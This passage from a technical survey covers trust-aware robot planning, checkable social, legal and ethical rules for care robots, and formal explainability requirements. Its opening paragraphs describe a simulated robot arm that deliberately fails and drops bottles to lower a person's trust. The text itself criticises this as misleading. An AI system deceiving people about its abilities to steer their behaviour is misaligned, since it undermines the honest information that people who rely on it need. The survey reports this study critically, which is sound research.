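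In the opposite case, the robot needs to lower trust. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the arm a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. The robot first tests the person's trust by reaching for the can. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately drops the bottles, so that the person is likely to step in when it finally reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

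The simulation strongly supports calibrating trust, or matching it to what the robot can do, instead of simply increasing it. The method is much less attractive, because dropping bottles on purpose misleads the person about how well the robot handles them, and the scores do not penalise this. Chen and colleagues also assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, so somebody who discovered the trick might stop behaving as the model predicts. Their robot arm could not speak, but if a robot can, warning the person that it usually drops glasses would be simpler and more honest.

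*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) applies the idea to route planning. It models trust and drivers' decisions to take over the steering using data from 100 online participants. Another 22 people then tried the routes in a driving simulator. They were less likely to take over on the trust-based route than on the route that ignored trust, and they gave more positive answers about it afterwards. Fewer takeovers are an improvement only if the car can handle the situations it encounters, because drivers who trust a car too much also take over less.

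Robots that meet the same people repeatedly may have to balance trust against influence. A robot that always gives way in a corridor is easy to predict, but people may learn to push past it. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), earlier planners maintained the robot's long-term influence by making it unpredictable, which reduced safety margins and made people trust it less. The BAIT controller estimates the person's hidden state during the interaction and weighs influence against transparency when it plans. In a user study, people trusted it significantly more than controllers designed only for influence. It also preserved the task performance that was lost with controllers designed only for trust.

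### Trust as a requirement

In all these planners, trust matters only because it affects the score. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes trust part of the specification instead. The team included Kwiatkowska, one of the designers of PRTL*, but used a simpler logic. Its formulas combine facts about the car's position with conditions on the car's estimate of the driver's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each formula must become true within a finite time, so an ordinary finite automaton can track it. The planner combines this automaton with a trust model based on data from the same 100 people and computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula.

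One task was to visit junctions G, J and L in that order, while trust never fell below 2 and was probably at least 6 on arrival at L. Yu and colleagues wrote this as

¬low U F(atG ∧ F(atJ ∧ F(atL ∧ high))).

As printed, the formula does not express the requirement about low trust. F q is true from the start if q ever comes, so p U F q means the same as F q, and the condition ¬low has no effect. The printed definition of "low" has a separate fault, because it requires the probability of the lowest trust level to exceed 1, which cannot happen. A formula that does express the requirement is

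¬low U (atG ∧ (¬low U (atJ ∧ (¬low U (atL ∧ high))))),

with "low" redefined, for instance as a probability above 0.5 that trust is at its lowest level.

Yu and colleagues then tested the planned routes on 21 drivers in a simulator, where the car met pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks:

| Route | Predicted probability of satisfying the formula | Drivers for whom it was satisfied |
|---|---|---|
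| A to L | 0.836 | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| H to E | 0.729 | 17 of 21 (81%) |

The predictions look good, but with 21 drivers the 95% confidence intervals are about 64% to 97% and 58% to 95%, so a considerably worse model could have passed the same test. If the software used the formulas as printed, the results also do not show that trust stayed above the lowest level. The trust-aware routes satisfied the formulas in 85% of drives and the shortest routes in 77.5%, a difference of about three drives. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones.

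Seeing the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always increase the drivers' trust, and trust that had been low for a long time was hard to rebuild. In the repeated trust game, by contrast, every investment raises Bob's belief. Some drivers said they might have trusted the car more if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians. The planner could only choose which roads to take, so it could avoid incidents that worried the driver but could not change how the car braked.

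## Checking social, legal and ethical rules for care robots

A care robot can wrong a person who trusts it completely, for instance by calling an ambulance after they have told it not to. One way to prevent this is to write explicit rules for how the robot should treat people, in a form that a tool can check. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for this purpose in 2022.

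Calinescu and colleagues describe five stages that lead from general norms to a robot that follows them. Developers list what the robot can do, elicit the rules, check that the rules make sense together, build them into the robot, and verify its design. The running example is again the home assistant ALMI.

### From capabilities to rules

ALMI runs on a mobile robot with an arm. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose its two tasks, cooking assistance and emergency calls. The list of the robot's capabilities contains events, which happen at an instant ("mealtime", "call emergency support"), and measures, which are values the robot can look up when it needs them ("the user is busy"). Norms affect this list. For example, a camera that detects falls also films visitors, and a robot that can tell when somebody is unwell should have a way to get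 help.

In the second stage, ethicists, lawyers, users and others write rules of the form "when trigger then response", often with a time limit. An exception, or defeater, starts with "unless" and may have its own response. Three of ALMI's rules are:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime. | Tell the user within 10 minutes. | If the user is busy, postpone the reminder. |
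| R2 | The smoke alarm goes off. | Call emergency support within 2 minutes. | none |
| R3 | The robot detects a person on the floor. | Call emergency support within 4 minutes. | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes. |

An exception that specifies no response only cancels the rule. If R3 ended at "unless the person does not assent", the robot would be free to call or not. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) defends this reading with the everyday sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which leaves open whether she joins remotely from Rome.

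Rules with several exceptions are harder to interpret. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a robot that guides exercise sessions shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the user did too few repetitions (then it encourages them), unless it has already encouraged them (then it asks what they want), unless the exercise has caused a physical problem (then it suspends the session and alerts a nurse). The robot uses a translation by Troquard and colleagues in which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply, so somebody who finishes every repetition but is in pain gets the next exercise. In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception that applies decides the response, so the robot would alert the nurse. The exercise robot's designers chose the order to distinguish low motivation from injury,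 and left severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But a nurse reading the rule could easily expect to be alerted whenever the exercise causes a physical problem.

### A fall and a fire

The conflict between R2 and R3 in the earlier example depends on when the smoke alarm goes off. Suppose somebody falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off at minute *a*. R3 forbids a call during the interval [0, 4], and R2 requires one during [*a*, *a* + 2]. The robot cannot obey both rules if the second interval lies entirely within the first, that is, when 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 2.

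| Smoke alarm, minutes after the fall | R2 requires a call between | Permitted times with a 4-minute ban | Permitted times with a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | none | after 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | none | after 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | none | all |
| 2.5 | 2.5 and 4.5 | after 4 | all |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | after 4 | all |

Calinescu and colleagues put the critical period at three minutes in their explanation, but the rules set it at two. If the alarm goes off after two and a half minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still have half a minute to call.

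The proposed one-minute ban removes the conflict in all these cases. If the alarm goes off at or after the fall, R2's deadline is at least two minutes after the fall, so the robot has at least a minute in which it may call. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also work.

The rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first, because R2 lets the robot wait before calling. Suppose somebody falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm, and the robot has not yet called. It has 30 seconds left to call, but the ban lasts 60. A robot that always calls as soon as the alarm goes off avoids this, but R2 does not require it to. The earlier exception for smoke alarms would resolve the conflict in either order.

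A toolkit called SLEEC-TK translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP so that FDR can find the original conflict. Tock-CSP is a version of CSP in which an event called tock marks the passing of one unit of time, here a minute. A two-minute deadline becomes a process that allows at most two tocks before the call, and a ban becomes one that blocks the call until enough tocks have passed. Suppose the alarm goes off one tock after the fall. Two tocks later, R2 allows no further tock without a call, and R3 blocks the call until the next tock. Neither event can happen, so the processes are stuck and the rules conflict.

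FDR also checks for redundant rules. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a firefighting drone. One rule requires the drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts near a person, and another requires it to do so within two seconds. The first rule is redundant because any drone that obeys the second also obeys the first.

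Comparing two rules at a time keeps each check small. A set of 17 rules has only 136 pairs, and Getir Yaman and colleagues expect robots to have tens of rules rather than hundreds. However, some faults involve three or more rules.

### Checking the whole rule set

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check all the rules together with a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC. In one example, a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes if a dressed user asks. A second rule requires it to announce at once that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the announcement. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, though neither does alone. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would no longer be redundant.

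The definitions use traces in which each state records the events, the values of the measures and the time. Let L(R) be the set of traces that obey every rule in R.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| redundancy | Removing a rule r allows no new traces: L(R∖{r}) ⊆ L(R). | the 30-minute curtain rule |
| conflict | The robot can reach a situation that triggers a rule, without having broken any, from which no continuation obeys them all. | R2 and R3 |
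| over-restrictiveness | The rules exclude a desired behaviour p: L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅. | The robot should stay with a fallen person for 30 minutes, but it must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of calling. |
| insufficiency | The rules allow an unwanted behaviour c: L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅. | R1 lets the robot postpone a busy user's mealtime reminder and then never give it. |

To check for these faults, LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into first-order logic, with each event as an object that has a time. R2 becomes "for every smoke alarm, there is an emergency call at most two minutes later". The tool adds a formula for the behaviour in question, and a satisfiability checker searches for a set of events that makes all the formulas true. The rules are insufficient if it finds such a set for an unwanted behaviour, and over-restrictive if none exists for a desired one. In the second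 case, the tool uses the checker's proof to identify the rules responsible and highlights them in the original rule language, so that a lawyer or ethicist can follow the diagnosis.

For ALMI, this method detects the problem with unconscious people discussed earlier, because R3 treats them as not assenting. Calinescu and colleagues classify this problem as over-restrictiveness and conclude that the robot can never call emergency support for an unresponsive person on the floor. However, R3 as they print it prevents a call only for the first four minutes.

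The repair adds a measure of whether the person responds. The new rule, R3′, still requires a call within four minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent. In that case, the robot must not call for one minute. To follow R3′, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect a reply.

Feng and colleagues tried their method in nine case studies, including care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped to find 62 issues in them, about one for every four rules. Checking is therefore worthwhile even for rules that specialists have written carefully, though the count does not show how many of the issues would have harmed anyone. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports that the developers later improved the tool's interface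 and diagnoses and tried them with four people from different disciplines.

### Does the design obey the rules?

In the fourth stage, engineers build the rules into the robot. They train it on examples of the rules being followed and broken, such as falls where the person does or doesn't assent to a call for help. They also add guardrails, programs that block forbidden actions while the robot is running. The guardrail that Calinescu and colleagues describe for R3′ lifts the ban on calling if there is also a smoke alarm, an exception that R3′ lacks. If the alarm goes off 20 seconds after somebody falls and refuses help, a robot that calls immediately follows its guardrail but breaks R3′. The exception is sensible, but it should be in the rule so that the checkers can take it into account.

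The last stage verifies the design, which engineers draw in RoboChart and translate automatically into tock-CSP. A design conforms to a rule if each of its traces matches a trace the rule allows, ignoring events that don't appear in the rule. The remaining events must have the same order and timing, and the measures must have the same values. Ordinary refinement would be too strict, because a robot does many things that a rule about falls does not cover.

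In the ALMI example, the engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The check returns a counterexample in which the robot announces the meal, starts fetching ingredients and then detects a person on the floor. Three tocks (minutes) pass before the robot abandons its task, and two more pass before it confirms the person's assent and calls for help. Because the call comes after five minutes, the design violates R3, and the engineers have to let emergencies interrupt tasks.

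Sometimes the rule is at fault instead. One rule forbids the firefighting drone to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm, because its operators may be standing there. In the counterexample, the alarm sounds, the battery becomes critical one tock later and the drone flies home. Changing the design to obey the rule would keep the drone in the air with a nearly empty battery, perhaps above bystanders. It would be better to add an exception to the rule that lets the drone land elsewhere.

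A conformance check is useful only if the design has the capabilities that the rule mentions. Five experts in ethics, law, psychology and engineering wrote rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. The drone had 17 rules, including four samples from the researchers, but only 8 applied to its existing design. For the dressing robot, only 6 of the experts' 14 rules applied. Getir Yaman and colleagues had encouraged the experts to imagine extra functions, so these figures are weak evidence of how often rules fail to fit designs in practice. They also warn that FDR may be unable to handle large timed models, which it is not optimised for.

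### Enforcing the rules at runtime

Some norms become known only after deployment, when the robot meets a particular user. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that applies the rules while the robot works, and illustrates it with firefighting drones. The system turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention, runs the rules as an executable model, and sends the robot any action they require, overriding whatever the robot had planned. People can add or remove rules without changing the robot's other software.

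*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* evaluates its system with nine rules for a humanoid that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet at a rehabilitation centre. In 750 tests with random conditions, the system always chose the action that the rules required. The tests did not assess whether the rules are wise, so a case in which a patient finished every repetition in pain would count as correct.

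The system took 76.1 ms on average to respond, and never more than 104 ms. In tests with artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, the time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed below about 300 ms for sets of around 300 clauses, while the rehabilitation robot's rule set has only 23 clauses.

These tests used simulated perception, so they did not include the harder task of recognising that somebody is tired or in pain. The team also tried one rule on a real humanoid, but that prototype does not yet support time limits, so it could not enforce R2 or R3, which consist mostly of them.

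### Degrees of dress and distress

The robot also has to decide when a vague word in a rule applies. The curtain rule discussed earlier depends on whether the user is undressed and whether they are "highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* handles these terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

Users first decide how much each kind of garment contributes to being dressed. In the example, a dress counts as 1, nightwear as 0.8, trousers or a skirt as 0.5, a top as 0.4 and socks as 0.1. The threshold for being dressed is 0.8, so a T-shirt and trousers, which add up to 0.9, are enough. Extra pairs of socks add nothing, because the algorithm counts each value only once.

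The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. A heart rate can be partly "medium" and partly "high", so several combinations of levels may apply at once. Each combination i has a typical distress value Dᵢ of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). Its weight wᵢ is the degree to which its least fitting condition applies. The overall distress is the weighted average

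D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the paper's example, D* is 0.635. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

The method's main advantage is that people can see and dispute the numbers. The threshold for distress is questionable. If only medium and high values contribute, a D* of 0.635 gives medium 55% of the weight and high only 45%, yet the paper classifies the user as highly distressed. Exercise or a fever could also raise the readings. The paper presents a worked example rather than a trial, so it does not show how often the robot would expose someone who was only out of breath.

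### Who writes the rules, and when they are complete

The people who choose such thresholds and rules are mostly specialists. The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists four people who wrote rules for ALMI, whose fields are computer science, social and moral psychology, moral psychology and law, and engineering. Four academics in fields related to computing, who have all published on SLEEC rules, reviewed the rules for the rehabilitation robot. Neither group seems to have included a patient, nurse or carer, although potential users helped choose ALMI's tasks.

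Even specialists can disagree about what a rule is for. One of the rehabilitation robot's rules forbids it from sharing a patient's data without consent. One reviewer considered this a legal requirement, while two others thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The robot behaves the same way in either case, but the reason affects whether the rule should change if the law does.

The choice of participants matters more when rules conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) examines a network of sensors that monitors a patient's health. LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict between respecting a patient's withdrawal of consent and completing outdoor monitoring that had already started. The system's engineer and two requirements engineering experts negotiated a solution. The engineer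 objected that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. They agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits it, and drop the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. The new rules are consistent, but the sensors keep collecting data after the patient has asked for less monitoring. A patient involved in the negotiation might have insisted on a way to take the sensors off.

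No tool can establish that a rule set is complete. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in all conceivable circumstances, and Calinescu and colleagues cite this as an open problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds that behaviour that seems obviously reasonable to people is very hard to express as requirements. The check for insufficiency helps only with unwanted behaviours that somebody has thought to describe. For example, R3 applies only to people on the floor, so ALMI's three rules never require a call when somebody collapses in an armchair. In practice, developers stop when discussions raise no new concerns, which depends on who takes part. Calinescu and colleagues want formal criteria for when to stop.

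### When the robot misjudges assent

Even a complete and consistent rule set relies on the robot's sensors. If the robot misjudges whether a person assents or responds, R3′ can require the wrong action:

| The person | The robot's reading | Effect of R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| refuses help | assents | It must call against the person's wishes. |
| wants help | responsive, no assent | It must not call for one minute, and need not call later. |
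| is unconscious | responsive, no assent (it hears the television) | It must not call for one minute, and need not call later. |
| refuses in a whisper | unresponsive | It must call against the person's wishes. |

Calling an ambulance against a person's wishes wrongs them, but they can usually send it away, whereas a missed call may be fatal. The conformance check cannot detect either error because it applies the rule to the same measured values that the design uses, so a robot that leaves an unconscious person on the floor can pass.

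A safer rule would make the robot ask again after a minute and call unless it hears a clear refusal. The Normative Requirements Repository's *Formalized Requirements in SLEEC DSL language* shows that ALMI's rule writers added an event named AskCallHelp to resolve a conflict, which may be a step in this direction. Suppose speech recognition mistakes "yes" for "no" 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, it would mishear both answers only 0.25% of the time. But a noisy room or slurred speech can cause both errors, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

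Timing causes a further problem. Getir Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a query with an immediate answer, and in the semantics of Feng and colleagues, a rule's conditions depend on the measures' values when the rule is triggered. When the robot detects somebody on the floor, it has not yet asked them anything. If "assents" starts as false and "responsive" as true, the ban applies to everyone who falls, even those who ask for help seconds later. One solution is to trigger the rule when the person answers or after 30 seconds without a reply.

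## Checking whether a robot is transparent to the people it affects

ALMI can follow every rule about falls and still leave somebody on the floor wondering why it isn't calling for help. If it told them that it had understood their answer as "no", they could correct it. Doing so once would be an explanation, but ALMI would be explainable only if everybody in that position could find out the reason every time. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) draws this distinction and treats explainability as a property of a whole system, so engineers can specify and check it in advance.

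### What the standard and the law ask for

Definitions of transparency vary, but IEEE 7001-2021, an engineering standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, specifies what robot makers have to do. It sets levels from 0 (none) to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material, while higher levels require the robot to answer "Why did you just do that?" and, at a higher level still, "What would you do if …?".

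The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, contains two transparency rules that matter for robots. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* summarises Article 50, which requires providers and deployers to disclose certain uses of AI, including interaction with people, and has applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to come with clear instructions. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, so Article 13 does not directly require transparency to patients.

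Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a robot-assisted triage system for emergency departments. It suggests diagnoses by applying rules that clinicians wrote, and its designers deliberately made this reasoning open to examination. A clinician can trace a suggestion back to a rule, but a patient with chest pain needs a different kind of explanation.

Article 13 does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, amendments adopted in July 2026 took machinery, including robots that count as machinery, out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to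 the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. The software in many household robots may therefore not be classed as a high-risk safety component.

Some of these duties are easy to formalise and others are not:

| Duty | Possible formal version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
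| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. | G(interacting → O told), where O means "now or at some earlier point" | whether they heard it |
| Answer "Why did you just do that?" | Every such question gets an answer within five seconds. | whether the answer is true |
| Let deployers interpret the output. | Whenever the output occurs, the deployer knows its cause. | whether real people work the cause out |
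| Supply clear instructions. | none | Somebody has to try them on readers. |

An ordinary model checker can handle the first two. The third needs a definition of knowledge and a definition of cause.

### Knowing a cause

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) give both definitions in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, using a logic called YLTL², where the Y stands for "why". They treat an explanation as information that must reach a particular person, much as computer security treats a leak as information that must not reach someone.

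What a person knows depends on what they can observe. The formula K<sub>a</sub> φ, "person a knows φ", is true at step i of a trace if φ is true at step i of every trace that has looked the same to person a up to that step. A nurse who sees only that the cart hasn't come does not know that it is stranded, because a trace in which the cart is slow would look the same to the nurse.

For causes, Finkbeiner and colleagues use the smallest changes that would have prevented the effect. Their example is a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer lowers the price at every step and the first bidder wins. If several people make the first bid at the same step, any of them may win. In this run, Bidder 1 loses:

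| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer | open | open | open | closed |
| Bidder 1 | | | bids | |
| Bidder 2 | | bids | | wins |
| Bidder 3 | | | bids | |

Suppose only Bidder 1's actions can change. A bid at step 1 would have won, and a bid at step 2 would have tied with Bidder 2 and might have won. Either change is enough, so the cause of the loss is that Bidder 1 bid at neither step.

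The general definition compares traces by where they differ from the actual one. A trace is at least as close as another if all its differences also occur in the other. It does not count differences, so a trace that changes only step 1 cannot be ranked against one that changes only step 2. Let A be the set of actions that may change. The cause of an effect ψ is then the set of all sequences of A-actions for which ψ still occurs, and also occurs on every trace that is at least as close to the actual one and has the same actions outside A. Preventing ψ requires a sequence of A-actions outside this set.

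The requirement that a can explain ψ combines the two definitions:

G(ψ → ∃C K<sub>a</sub>(C ⇝<sub>A</sub> ψ))

Here C ⇝<sub>A</sub> ψ means that C is the cause of ψ among the actions in A. The formula requires that whenever ψ occurs, a knows what caused it. The order of ∃C and K<sub>a</sub> matters. Every effect has some cause under this definition, so K<sub>a</sub> ∃C would require only that a know some cause exists, which is always true. With ∃C first, the same C must be the cause on every trace that a considers possible.

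The property has three versions, which differ in the actions A contains. In the internal version, A contains only a's own actions, so a learns what they could have done differently. In the external version, A contains everyone else's actions, and in the full version it contains everyone's, including a's. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a system with the full property also has the other two.

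### One auction, three designs

In the *blind* design, Bidder 1 sees only their own bids, their own result and whether the auction is open. To Bidder 1, the run in the table looks the same as one in which Bidder 2 bids at step 1. In that other run, a bid at step 2 would have come too late, so the only cause of the loss is that Bidder 1 did not bid at step 1. Bidder 1 can't tell the two runs apart, and the cause of the loss differs between them, so Bidder 1 does not know the cause and the internal requirement fails.

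The *public* design shows everybody's bids, so Bidder 1 can work out when a bid would have won. Only the way a tie was resolved stays hidden. If Bidder 1 tied for first and lost, the same bid could have won, so the cause is the empty set and Bidder 1 knows the loss was bad luck.

Showing all the bids gives away more than an explanation needs. Finkbeiner and colleagues state a privacy requirement in the same logic, G ¬K<sub>1</sub> b₂, which means that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding. The public design plainly breaks it. In the third design, the auction is blind except that it broadcasts a signal when the first bid arrives. In the run above, the signal comes at step 2, which tells Bidder 1 when they should have bid without revealing who did. The prototype returned these verdicts:

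| Design | Internal | External | Full | Bidder 2's bids private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blind | no | no | no | yes |
| public | yes | yes | yes | no |
| first-bid signal | yes | no | no | only with three or more bidders |

With two bidders, a signal that Bidder 1 didn't cause must come from Bidder 2. The external version fails in the third design because later bids matter too. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at steps 2 and 3, Bidder 3 bids at step 3, and Bidder 1 bids at step 4. For Bidder 1 to win, all three earlier bids would have to be absent, but the signal shows only that somebody bid at step 2.

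The privacy formula also covers less than the word "private" suggests. It only rules out Bidder 1 knowing that Bidder 2 is bidding, so Bidder 1 may still know that Bidder 2 is not. In the third design, each open step that passes without a signal reveals that nobody, including Bidder 2, has accepted the price yet. The formula also doesn't cover what Bidder 1 works out afterwards. In a blind auction with two bidders that is open for a single step, a Bidder 1 who bids and loses can infer that Bidder 2 bid as well, but the formula still holds because Bidder 1 learns this one step late. A designer who wants to hide these facts needs stronger formulas.

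The same trade-off can arise with robots. Suppose several hospital wards share a robot cart, which serves whichever ward asks first in each round. A nurse whose request fails wants to know whether asking earlier would have helped. A public list of requests would answer this, but it would also show when the psychiatric ward orders sedatives. If at least three wards share the cart, the message "first request received at 9:10" gives the nurse the answer without revealing which ward was served. But if the cart sometimes skips a round to recharge without announcing it, an earlier request might have made no difference. The nurse then can't tell why the request failed, so the cart needs a second message to report skipped rounds.

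### When an exact cause is too much to ask

Finkbeiner and colleagues also checked rock paper scissors, where each player learns only whether they drew or lost. All three requirements hold for a loss. A player who loses with rock knows that the opponent chose paper.

A popular variant adds a well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock can't tell whether the opponent chose paper or the well. Scissors would have beaten paper but lost to the well, so the player doesn't know exactly which changes would have helped, and the internal requirement fails. The external requirement holds because the player knows which of the opponent's moves would not have beaten rock. In the auction with a signal, the internal requirement held and the external one failed, so neither requirement implies the other.

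The failure in the variant is a little harsh, because the player can work out that choosing paper would have avoided the loss either way, with a win against the well or a draw against paper. The variant would pass the internal version of Finkbeiner and Siber's earlier requirement, under which the person need only know *one* alternative that might have changed the outcome. They also define a weak version, in which the person knows that some alternative would have worked but not which. For somebody whom a care robot keeps refusing, one alternative that works is probably more useful than a complete account of the cause, so the earlier definition may suit such robots better.

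### Comparing several traces at once

The run in which Bidder 1 loses is possible in both the blind and the public auction, but Bidder 1 knows the cause of the loss in only one of them. Inspecting that run alone therefore can't show whether Bidder 1 knows the cause. The model checker has to compare it with the other runs that Bidder 1 considers possible.

Properties of this kind are called hyperproperties, a term that Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008. Unlike an LTL formula, a hyperproperty is true or false of a whole set of traces. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes HyperLTL, which puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula. For example,

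∀π ∀π′ (l<sub>π</sub> ↔ l<sub>π′</sub>) → G(o<sub>π</sub> ↔ o<sub>π′</sub>)

means that any two runs with the same public input l always produce the same public output o. This rules out a system whose public output depends on a secret.

Some techniques that are safe in ordinary model checking are unsafe for hyperproperties such as privacy. If every trace of a model satisfies an LTL property, engineers can remove behaviours from the model and the property still holds. But removing behaviours can break privacy. If Bidder 3 leaves the third auction, nothing new happens in any remaining run, yet Bidder 1 can now infer who bid first. Abstraction is risky for the same reason, because it can add traces that the robot doesn't have. If one of these is the only alternative that hides a secret, the abstract model could preserve privacy even though the robot does not.

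### Reducing the check to a decidable problem

The variable C in the requirement stands for a set of infinite traces. No algorithm can check every formula in a logic that lets formulas quantify freely over such sets. YLTL² avoids this problem because it uses the sets only as causes, and an effect at a given moment of a given trace has exactly one cause. The model checker therefore only has to determine whether the cause is the same on all traces the person can't tell apart, without searching for C.

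Two sets are equal if everything belongs to both or to neither, so the reduction can replace the set with single traces. For every trace ρ, either ρ belongs to the cause on all the traces that the person considers possible, or it belongs to the cause on none of them. The reduction then encodes each trace as new atomic propositions, with a formula that forces them to follow the model's transitions. The result is a formula of QPTL, which is LTL with quantifiers over propositions. Computer scientists have long had an algorithm that decides whether such a formula can be true.

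The reduction covers a fragment of YLTL² that includes the internal, external and full requirements. Checking time for the whole fragment is non-elementary, meaning it can grow like a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) that gets taller as a formula nests more knowledge operators and causes. The three requirements have little nesting, and according to Finkbeiner and colleagues' analysis, checking them takes time exponential in the size of the effect but only polynomial in the size of the system.

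Nobody had built a tool for QPTL, so the prototype translates each problem into an equivalent one for AutoHyper, a model checker for HyperLTL. On a laptop-class processor, checking the internal requirement took about 0.8 seconds for an auction with two bidders and 7 to 8 seconds for one with five. No auction check took longer than 10.4 seconds. The time roughly doubles with each added bidder because the model grows exponentially.

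The largest reported model is a cooperative game with 12 players and 4,096 transitions. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and they all win if every coin matches. With more than two players, a player who sees only their own coin and the result can't tell whether changing that coin would have helped. The designers added a private signal, sent to a player whose coin was the only one that didn't match. This makes the game explainable in the internal sense for any number of players. A team of robots could use a similar signal to alert an operator whose command alone made a joint task fail.

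The prototype handles systems with up to several thousand states. Even the NuSMV model of the Care-O-bot's rules is far larger, so the prototype can't check that robot unless engineers can simplify the model without changing what each agent knows.

### Reasons for one particular run

Passing the check shows that an ideal observer could work out the cause. Someone may still need to compute it and put it into words, for example when investigators study a robot's log or engineers a long counterexample. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, October 2026) adapts two kinds of explanation from research on neural networks.

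A sufficient reason is a set of input events that guarantees the effect, whatever else happens. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would also guarantee the effect. In one example, a biased program shares a resource between two users, and once User 1 has made a request, User 2 can never get access. If both users request access at every step, User 1's request at step 0 is alone a minimal sufficient reason why User 2 never gets access.

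A contrastive explanation is a run that is as close as possible to the actual one, except that the effect does not happen. Any one of User 1's requests is a sufficient reason for User 1 getting access at some point, but a contrastive explanation has to remove every request. Engineers therefore need sufficient reasons to preserve good behaviour and contrastive explanations to avoid bad behaviour. Neither kind of explanation shows who is to blame. If two children throw stones at a bottle, either throw is a sufficient reason for the bottle breaking, but only the child whose stone arrived first broke it.

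Some effects have no minimal set of events as their reason. For example, User 1 gets access infinitely often because it makes infinitely many requests, but one can always remove another request from the set without losing the guarantee. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow temporal properties as reasons, such as "User 1 makes infinitely many requests". They prove that there is always exactly one minimal reason of this type.

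That result is less helpful to users than it appears. The minimal temporal reason consists of all the input sequences that lead to the effect, so it is the same for every run in which the effect occurs, as Frenkel and Rutman Moshe note. A nurse who asks why the cart was late this morning would get a description of everything that can make it late. An engineer may want this, but a set of events from this morning would help the nurse more.

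Checking a proposed sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. For minimal sets of events, the paper proves only that the problem is at least that hard, and its method may take doubly exponential time. The prototype checked each of seven small examples in about 0.4 seconds. An existing tool took 0.5 to 20 seconds on them, but it checks for a stricter notion of cause. The examples are written into the prototype's code, so engineers cannot yet apply it to a robot. The definitions have no knowledge operator, so a reason can be correct even if nobody knows it.

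### Ideal reasoners and real people

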